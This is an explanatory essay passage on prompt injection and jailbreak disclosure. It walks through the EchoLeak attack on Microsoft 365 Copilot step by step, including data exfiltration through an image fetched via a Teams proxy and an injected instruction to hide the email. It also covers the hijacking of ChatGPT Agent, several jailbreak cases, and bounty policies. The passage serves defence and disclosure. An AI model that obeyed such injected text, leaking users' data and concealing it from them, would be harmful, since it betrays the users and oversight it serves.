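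The vocabulary is still inconsistent. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces definitions in which prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters.

According to Pillar Security, a security company, however, two standard catalogues treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. One is from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, and it puts prompt injection first on its list for language models, under the label LLM01. The other is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which Pillar says files jailbreaking under AML.T0054. A team that sorts reports by these labels can therefore group a jailbreak that produces a rude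 poem with an attack that steals a user's email.

Other OWASP categories are more useful for telling them apart. HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* lists sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling (the surrounding program uses the model's output without checking it) and excessive agency (the model has more tools or permissions than its job requires). These three describe what the application allowed to happen. The list also includes misinformation, so being listed does not make something a breach. According to the internet company Akamai, the 2026 edition of the OWASP list still ranks prompt injection first but defines it more broadly, and it gives more weight to agents.

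### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant mail, files and chats and adding them to the prompt. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them email. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal company data by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses why each defence failed.

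1. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch prompt injections. Its instructions read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI.
2. Copilot retrieved the email together with confidential material. The researchers had written one long message with sections on many common office topics, so that a wide range of questions would bring it up. The outsider's text and the company's data then reached the model in the same prompt.
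3. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into a web link pointing to the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed some less common ways of writing one. The employee would still have had to click.
4. The researchers replaced the link with an image, because browsers fetch images without a click. The filter had the same gap for images.
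5. The browser would load images only from approved sites, which blocked the attacker's server. But one approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address it received. The stolen data went to Microsoft's service and from there to the attacker.

The email also contained a request not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of its answer. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image.

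Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary web defences, and both had common kinds of holes. Closing either hole would have stopped this attack, but Copilot would still have followed a stranger's instructions, and the next attacker would have looked for another way to get the data out.

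Aim reported the attack privately in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Both published on 11 June. The wait between report and publication was roughly three times CERT/CC's usual 45 days. Unlike in the router case, customers had nothing to install, so the advisory did not expose anyone who was slow to patch. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

The flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and received two severity scores, both listed in the vulnerability catalogue GCVE (2025). Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could work over the network, with no account and no action by the victim, and could take a great deal of data. Microsoft also judged that the damage could reach beyond the flawed component into something with separate permissions, which CVSS calls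 a change of scope, so the two bodies in effect disagreed about where the trust boundary lay. Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. The rest of the difference comes from Microsoft's judgement that the attacker could alter some data.

Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. This is true only in a limited sense, because researchers carried out the theft and there is no evidence that criminals used the attack. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The main difference was that the victim did not have to click on anything or point Copilot at a malicious page.

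Willison blames a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Checking a product for all three is a quick first test. The email assistant has all three if it can send replies.

### A hijacked agent and two ordinary bugs

The boundary can also fail in software that has little to do with language. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and can use websites where its user has logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two conventional vulnerabilities CAISI found, which under certain circumstances could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other sites.

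CAISI first thought the bugs were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that takes control of an agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. NIST has confirmed the collaboration but refers readers to the companies for details. The success rate and repair time therefore come from OpenAI, which does not say how many attempts the rate is based on.

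Testers who examined the software and the model separately might have reported two seemingly harmless bugs in the software and a hijacking of the model with no obvious consequence. A chain that works 50 per cent of the time is more than half as dangerous as a reliable one, because an attacker can set the same trap for many people.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not work here

OpenAI could repair the conventional bugs in a day because somebody could find and change the faulty code. Nobody can point to a faulty line of code that makes a model obey instructions in a stranger's email. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection has misled experienced engineers on this point.

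In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form and a poorly written program runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, no matter how developers mark its text, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

When Willison named the attack, he hoped for a defence like parameterised queries. One OpenAI model already accepted the instruction and the text in separate fields, but it still followed instructions in the text. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered separating instructions from text extremely difficult, if not impossible, on existing models.

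David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model is "inherently confusable", so the NCSC advises limiting what a successful attack can do. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The email assistant could then summarise the newsletter but couldn't access the calendar while doing so. It also couldn't enter a genuine appointment from a client's email without asking, and such chores are a large part of why people want an assistant.

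Willison's *Prompt injection* discusses Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which is a little more permissive. Under this rule, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or data, or it can change things or communicate externally. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. A Meta researcher replied that any system that matters counts as sensitive. That interpretation makes the rule safer, but fewer useful agents satisfy it.

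Limits of this kind work best in ordinary code, which blocks an action no matter what the model writes, though such code has bugs too. Claude's web tool, for example, could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a malicious site could exploit the last of these. The site offered the model a series of links, and the model's choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, but no similar fix can block every wording that might persuade a model.

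Evidence since the NCSC's post suggests that attacks can be made to succeed less often, but not that they can be ruled out. By October 2025 a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting each attack to the defence. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Newer models do much better. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where a classifier rather than the user decides which actions to allow.

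Those 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, a clean result on 72 scenarios is compatible with a weakness in about 4 per cent of similar ones, and an attacker will look for scenarios unlike those tested. In August the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80 per cent of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran code that quietly loaded a malicious file from it. A reader pointed out, and Willison acknowledged, that this was not really prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. A test that counted only cases where the model followed such instructions would therefore have missed the breach. Rehberger recommends running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys, which limits the damage from either kind of attack.

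Research on the causes favours the NCSC's view. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who wrote a piece of text partly from its style, sometimes more than from the markers around it. Rewording injected text so that it sounded less like a model's own reasoning cut the average success rate of their attacks from 61 to 10 per cent. Such a large drop from a small change in wording suggests that models still do not reliably identify the boundary. OpenAI also says that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

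### What testers can borrow from penetration testing

Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. The two sides agree beforehand which systems, accounts and methods the testers may use. Without the owner's authorisation, the same work would be a crime. Authorisation matters more for prompt injection than for most jailbreaks, because a careless test on a live product could expose another person's email. A careful tester sends the email containing the injected prompt from one of their own accounts and reads it in another that contains only invented secrets.

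Threat models also carry over well from security testing. In Reddy and Gujral's one-paragraph threat model for EchoLeak, the attacker can email an employee but cannot query Copilot and has no inside help, the spam filter delivers the message, and the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. Readers can quickly see that most companies using Copilot met these conditions.

A report needs to describe the testers' access just as precisely. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI's post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the work was voluntary and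 relied on access to non-public tools and safeguard details. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of them about ordinary configuration errors that let content in or out without triggering moderation. Some of these failures would have been much harder for real attackers to find. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an outsider who tried. A report that left out these conditions would make the product look weaker than it was.

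The security practice of writing reproducible reports is harder to apply to language models. A penetration tester can normally exploit a flaw again after finding it, whereas CAISI's attack chain failed about half the time. Randomness also makes fixes harder to confirm. If an attack used to work on half of independent tries, five failures in a row are good evidence of a fix, because an unrepaired product would produce them only about 3 per cent of the time. If the attack worked on only 5 per cent of tries, similar confidence would take about 60 failures in a row.

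The product may also change between the report and the retest. A conventional report lists the affected version, but the EchoLeak record has only a dash in that field because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. If an attack stops working, the vendor may have fixed the flaw deliberately, or an unannounced update may have blocked the attack only until the next update.

It can be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Penetration testers often prove a break-in by retrieving a harmless file from a place they should not be able to reach. But Greshake and colleagues showed that an injected instruction can make a search assistant leave out a source or slant a summary, and a slanted summary looks much like a poor one. Schwarz found that instructions could also persist in a conversation and take effect several turns later, after a harmless request. A session that looks normal may therefore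 still be under an attacker's influence, and removing that influence may require deleting saved notes and memories as well as starting a new chat.

Majumdar and colleagues' main complaint is that testers examine AI models and neglect the systems around them. They draw on the history of red teaming, the usual name for this kind of adversarial testing. It comes from Prussian war games in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and by the 1980s the US National Security Agency was using red teams on classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues would keep testing an AI system until it is retired, using findings about the system to guide tests of the model and vice versa. They concede that security practice may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

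EchoLeak and ChatGPT Agent support them, since a test of the model alone would have revealed neither the Teams service that fetched any address nor the two conventional bugs. Model tests are still useful because they are easier to repeat, and a company whose model runs inside thousands of other firms' products cannot test every one of them. But a low injection rate gives little assurance to a firm whose assistant can reach the payroll. Its testers can learn more by assuming an injection has already succeeded and checking what the assistant can still do.

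## The case for reporting jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities

The researchers who found EchoLeak knew whom to tell, and Microsoft fixed Copilot before they published. People who find jailbreaks often have more trouble reporting them. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of guidance on building a chemical weapon, but the only reply was automatic. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that AI needs the kind of coordinated disclosure software security has had for decades.

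Supporters of reporting jailbreaks this way start from the limits of in-house testing. Longpre and colleagues point out that developers can't test a general-purpose system in every setting where people will use it, and that outsiders bring different expertise, independence and speed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The developers may have known about some of these jailbreaks and left them unfixed, but reports would have been useful at least for any they had missed.

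The same flaw also often turns up in several companies' models. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people usually report a flaw to a single vendor without checking whether others share it. If the first developer fixes a jailbreak in a week and the finder then publishes it, attackers can use it on every other affected model.

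The deadline is meant to stop the developer from delaying action on the report. There is some evidence that this works for ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and others as showing that outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect for jailbreaks, so supporters are reasoning by analogy on this point.

### Early cases

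In 2023 researchers at Google and elsewhere found an attack that made ChatGPT output text it had memorised from its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the researchers told OpenAI privately and published only after the standard 90 days, twice CERT/CC's usual embargo. The embargo held even though some of the researchers worked for a competitor. But this was an easy case for the software approach, because leaking training data resembles a breach of confidentiality, and most jailbreaks don't leak anything.

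The Time Bandit jailbreak was harder to report. In November 2024 a researcher named Kuszmar found that questions set in a particular period of history could bypass ChatGPT-4o's safeguards. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd, which runs its bug bounty, and the FBI and other US agencies showed no interest. SC Media reports that after failing to reach OpenAI directly, Kuszmar used VINCE, the vulnerability reporting system of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). (Both accounts rely on the news site BleepingComputer.) CERT/CC published a notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), on 30 January 2025, two to three months after the discovery. Kuszmar had spent some of that time looking for someone who would take the report.

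Three months later the CERT Coordination Center published another notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One of the jailbreaks had the model imagine a fictional scene and then adapted the scene until the model behaved as if it had no safeguards. Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* lists eight affected services, each from a different company, and reports that nearly identical prompts worked on all of them. Coordinators exist for cases like this, because no single developer could have fixed the problem for the others and a finder would otherwise have had to look for a contact at all eight companies.

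CERT/CC called the jailbreaks vulnerabilities in both notices, so its existing process can handle at least some jailbreaks, however the CVE rules are interpreted.

### Judging a flaw against what the developer promised

Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a process meant to handle a biased hiring tool as well as a security hole. CVE uses one definition of a vulnerability for every product, but under this process each developer would write a standard for its own system in an extended model card (a document describing what a model is for and how well it works).

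The card's intent section would state the system's purpose and the developer's measurable promises about it. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise to flag no more than one harmless program in a thousand. The scope section would list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A flaw is unexpected behaviour that neither section covers.

A report would then go through these steps:

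1. The finder submits sample inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that they violate the card.
2. The developer checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour really violates the card. It can also reject a report on statistical grounds, if it thinks the samples are unrepresentative.
3. A finder who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the developer's private data and settle the matter without necessarily showing that data to the finder.
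4. If the developer or the panel accepts the report, the developer starts work on a remedy. The samples join an automatic test that runs again on later versions, because a flaw repaired in one version can return in the next.

The panel is the biggest departure from current practice. When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can publish a working attack and let others judge. That is harder with a claim about bias, because an unrepresentative sample can make a fair model look unfair, and sometimes only the developer has the data to settle the question.

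The weak point is that the developer writes the card, so a company could avoid responsibility for jailbreaks by declaring them all out of scope. In one of the paper's examples, a language model is sold with no protections and its scope statement excludes prompt injection. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't say how many people would be enough. The panel could also make an out-of-scope problem public if it judged the problem serious enough.

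DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted a trial of parts of the process in August 2024. The organisers gave participants model cards and asked for statistically valid reports. The vendor responded to the reports, and a panel dealt with disputes. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written by one of the proposal's authors before the results were in, admits that the paper left out the drawbacks mostly because nobody had tested the process. Longpre and colleagues later wrote that the event showed that structured outside testing was feasible at scale. However, the trial was easier than ordinary reporting because the vendor had agreed to take part and was expecting the reports.

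### Telling everyone affected

Coordinated flaw disclosure mostly involves one finder and one developer. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors from 24 organisations, addresses flaws that affect many developers. Longpre and Appel summarise its three recommendations in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Testers should file standardised reports that name the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identify the policy it violates. If the flaw lies in the model's outputs, the report should also include how often those outputs appear. Developers should set up a reporting programme, promise safe harbor to testers who follow its rules, and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security ones. The third recommendation is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the model developers, hosting services, app makers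 and government agencies concerned. It would also set the length of the embargo for sensitive flaws, handle requests to extend it, and eventually inform the public.

British agencies took a more cautious line in September 2025. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project with the NCSC, examined how far cyber security methods could help protect AI safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the agencies drew on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and on UK AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They set out principles for two kinds of scheme, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes.

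Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main recommendations. A programme should define its scope clearly so participants know what counts as success. The developer should look for weaknesses itself and deal with the first ones before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. The agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Although they supported the software approach, they left several hard questions open, including how developers should fix the weaknesses, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, like the jailbreak in CERT/CC's second notice.

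Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an answer to most of these questions, an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would have four functions:

- **Taking in reports.** It would accept them all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
- **Grading.** It would rate severity on a common scale developed with the leading companies, and have outside specialists check the most serious outputs.
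- **Coordinating the fix and the disclosure.** It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share remedies, such as data for training classifiers.
- **Rewarding and publishing.** After the embargo it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund supplied by the companies, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

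Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rules, run year-round programmes, share jailbreak data and narrow the confidentiality agreements that testers sign, all without waiting for a clearinghouse. Anthropic has already taken a step in this direction with a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report to it, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an equivalent for biological and chemical weapons.

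The proposals differ on whether finders must identify themselves. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports, which would help testers who fear losing their accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check everyone's identity, which would make it easier to enforce embargoes on dangerous findings. Both reasons are good, so a clearinghouse might have to accept anonymous reports of milder flaws and require names for the worst. Its funding could also create a conflict of interest, because the companies paying for the bounties would be the ones whose products it graded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave search for jailbreaks themselves, so they would also benefit from the bounties and the credit.

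Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent, with three recipients and about 22 per cent with twelve. A coordinator therefore has to choose recipients with some care, and may want to send the full prompt only to developers whose models the jailbreak works on.

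### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, a free reporting website with public code, is the closest thing to a working version of these ideas. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed the 12 reporting channels mentioned earlier. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from security coordinators, incident databases, bounty platforms, safety groups and policy bodies.

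They found five problems. First, reporting channels are hard to find, and a developer often has two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

The second problem is that the channels differ in what they accept and how they classify it. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bug bounty.

Third, the forms collect very different amounts of information. MITRE ATLAS's form has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7. Most collect little information about the system beyond the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, how the tester reached the model (for example, through the website or another company's product) and sometimes the country, because of local law.

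Fourth, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to, though recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to handle first.

Few reporting channels give guidance on material that is illegal to possess. A tester who finds that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by attaching the images to a report.

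FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

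The reporter also selects the affected systems, and the site uses this to suggest recipients. It then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read and convert to their own forms. The reporter decides who gets the file, and can download it without sending it to anyone. By default the site keeps no copy, so it doesn't build up a central store of working jailbreaks that somebody could steal. A clearinghouse that graded reports and hosted training data would find it much harder to avoid building up such a store.

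Testers wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so the site shows only the questions relevant to each case. The consultation also led to smaller changes. The designers renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because filling it in had seemed to mean admitting wrongdoing. They also split the severity rating in two, because sycophancy may do little harm to any one user but a lot across millions.

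When the site opened on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called it a demo in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. For other organisations, it gave the reporter a list of recipients and a file to download. One of the working links was to VINCE, where staff at CERT/CC and a related AI security team review reports. If they think a report warrants action, they contact the affected vendors and can issue CVE numbers.

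Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage in August and noted that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage. No figures on its use seem to have appeared since. The paper leaves for later whether the site increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The channels the site connects to also keep changing. According to the CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC) *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, since 17 November 2026 anyone who wants CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, to act on a vulnerability has had to use a new system called VINCE-NT. Reporting to CERT/CC through the older VINCE is no longer enough to get CISA to act.

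### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a tester finds a way to reword requests that gets past the safeguards of assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In fresh sessions, it works on 30 of 50 attempts with one assistant, 12 of 50 with another and 4 of 50 with the third. The tester wants to tell all three companies. Longpre and colleagues' survey, which examined reporting forms between July 2025 and January 2026, gives an idea of the paperwork this would involve.

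| Form | Accepts | Compulsory fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content report | safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| FLARE-AI | any flaw or incident | 6 | 17–30 |

The three company forms have between 19 and 23 compulsory fields in total and FLARE-AI has 6, so using FLARE-AI saves some work, but not much. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At that rate, reporting to three would take about two hours, which is unlikely to deter someone who has spent a week on the jailbreak.

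Scope causes more trouble, because the tester has to call the same finding a vulnerability on two forms and a safety incident on the third. OpenAI also has the Bugcrowd form, and testers may not know which of its two forms to use. Google's programme excludes jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who tried the reporting buttons inside its product instead. They got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

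A single report would also provide better evidence. If the third developer received only its own result and tried the method five times, there would be about a 66 per cent chance (0.92⁵) that no attempt would work, and the developer might close the case. If it also knew that the method works on 60 per cent of attempts elsewhere, it would have good reason to keep trying.

Routing a report doesn't bring jailbreaks into scope at Google or get three companies to agree on a disclosure date. If one company needs two weeks and another needs three months, the tester has to negotiate or hand the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which turns some cases down.

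### Without a reproducible bug or a patch

The usual objection is that these rules were made for faults like the router's login bug, which a tester can reproduce at will and the maker can patch. Cattell and colleagues accept much of this, writing that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that fixing one may require retraining it or redefining its purpose.

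Their answer to the reproducibility problem is to report a success rate. A developer can check a claim such as "This method works on 12 of 50 attempts in fresh sessions" if the report gives the model version and the scoring rules. The automatic re-testing they propose would also help with products that change without notice. This seems to me a good answer, and a careful tester would record the necessary details anyway.

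The lack of a patch is a harder objection to answer. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's work on many-shot jailbreaking partly supports them, since screening and altering the prompts worked better than further training. It is unclear whether such fixes last. They also don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't add a classifier to copies on other people's computers.

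Cattell and colleagues suggest that disclosure can be worthwhile even without a fix, because users can change what they do. For example, an employer can stop using a biased hiring tool. This reasoning applies much less to a jailbreak for weapons instructions, because the people in danger mostly aren't the ones using the product and can't protect themselves by reading a notice.

Some supporters therefore apply the software rules only where they fit well. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A weakness counts as one only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious actors meaningful help towards concrete, near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks and those tied to cyber attacks or biological weapons.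 It calls these a small minority of safeguard weaknesses and classes most of the rest as behavioural flaws.

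## The case that most model misbehaviour is not a security flaw

Transluce gives developers advance notice of only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses. Many developers use an even narrower standard, paying outsiders for security vulnerabilities but excluding jailbreaks, false statements and offensive answers from their main bounties, even when testers can easily produce them.

### A bad answer is not a break-in

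A user might talk a chatbot into writing a cruel poem about a politician and send the transcript to the company's security team. The team first checks whether anyone's data or account is at risk, and none is, because the user has crossed no trust boundary. The poem doesn't meet the usual security definition of a vulnerability, which Red Hat, a business software company, applies to AI systems.

The team also has nothing to patch, unlike the maker of the router with the login bug. The model generated the poem from billions of learned numbers, and retraining it to refuse such requests may change how it handles innocent ones. OpenAI has given this as a reason to keep model problems out of bug bounties. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes the company as saying that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

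Some misbehaviour comes from features that people want. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of a social app that lets users import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use the same feature to build a database of users. Google's view is that companies should often protect such features against abuse at scale rather than disable them. Similarly, a novelist needs a model that can write a convincing bigot, but someone else can use that ability to collect insults. Watching for accounts that request thousands of insults may work better than taking the ability away from novelists.

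Developers also worry about staff time. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that on 1 October 2026 Google paused its bounty for open-source software until 2027, because automated submissions had risen sharply and most were invalid. Staff can often reject a software bug report when the supposed attack doesn't run. Jailbreak reports are harder to reject, because staff may need hundreds of tries to rule out a rare success, and somebody has to read whatever a judge model wrongly flags. A few thousand machine-written jailbreak reports could leave a security team little time for serious vulnerabilities like EchoLeak.

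### Why Google prefers the feedback button

Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, reviewed the first year of Google's rewards for bugs in generative AI. Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to act, much the same as in its other programmes. It had excluded jailbreaks for three reasons:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess.
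- Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same bug.
- Any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully preventing them may be infeasible.

Reports were also difficult to reproduce, sometimes even with a clear video of the bad behaviour, because closely related models respond differently and further training can make a problem disappear and return. When an attempt failed, staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour appeared only about once in a hundred tries.

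Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025 and told finders to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained that the buttons capture details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and plan long-term training of the whole model.

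Google's new bounty pays the most, up to $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions, but an injection can cause several of the results that Google pays for, such as leaking a victim's data without approval, so an attack's result seems to matter more than its method.

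Some of Google's reasons are better than others. Duplicates are a reason not to pay for jailbreak reports, but a company can read a report without paying for it. The point about the user's own session doesn't account for the people most at risk from a serious jailbreak, who mostly aren't using the product. Brown and Jaycox themselves accepted that jailbreaks have real negative effects, and planned grants for researchers to study how to classify them and recognise duplicates.

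The third reason depends on how much jailbreaks have in common. If a thousand prompts use five techniques, a developer who learns of one technique may be able to block hundreds of prompts, even if they can never block them all. A report is much less useful if every prompt works for a different reason.

### What the other companies accept

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks from their general bounties. OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty in March for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, and excluded jailbreaks from that too. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes content problems, and Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report similar exclusions at Meta and SpaceXAI. The companies differ more in where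 they direct people who find these problems.

| Developer | Main exclusions | Other routes for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Google | jailbreaks and other content problems | feedback buttons in the product |
| OpenAI | jailbreaks | content report form; private campaigns that researchers apply to join |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | content problems; prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker | the security team's own portal, under "AI derived harm" |
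| Meta | jailbreaks and other content problems | none that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention |
| SpaceXAI | all "model issues" | a safety email address |
| Anthropic | jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | an email address; separate programmes for weapons-related and cyber jailbreaks |

OpenAI's safety bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account bans. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least 50 per cent of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it measures danger poorly because an attacker can try a less reliable injection on many people.

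Microsoft tells people who find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to report them directly to OpenAI. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot through a weakness in the underlying model could therefore be sent to OpenAI, whose public bounties don't accept jailbreaks. They could avoid this by reporting Copilot's answer to Microsoft as a content problem, if they know about that option.

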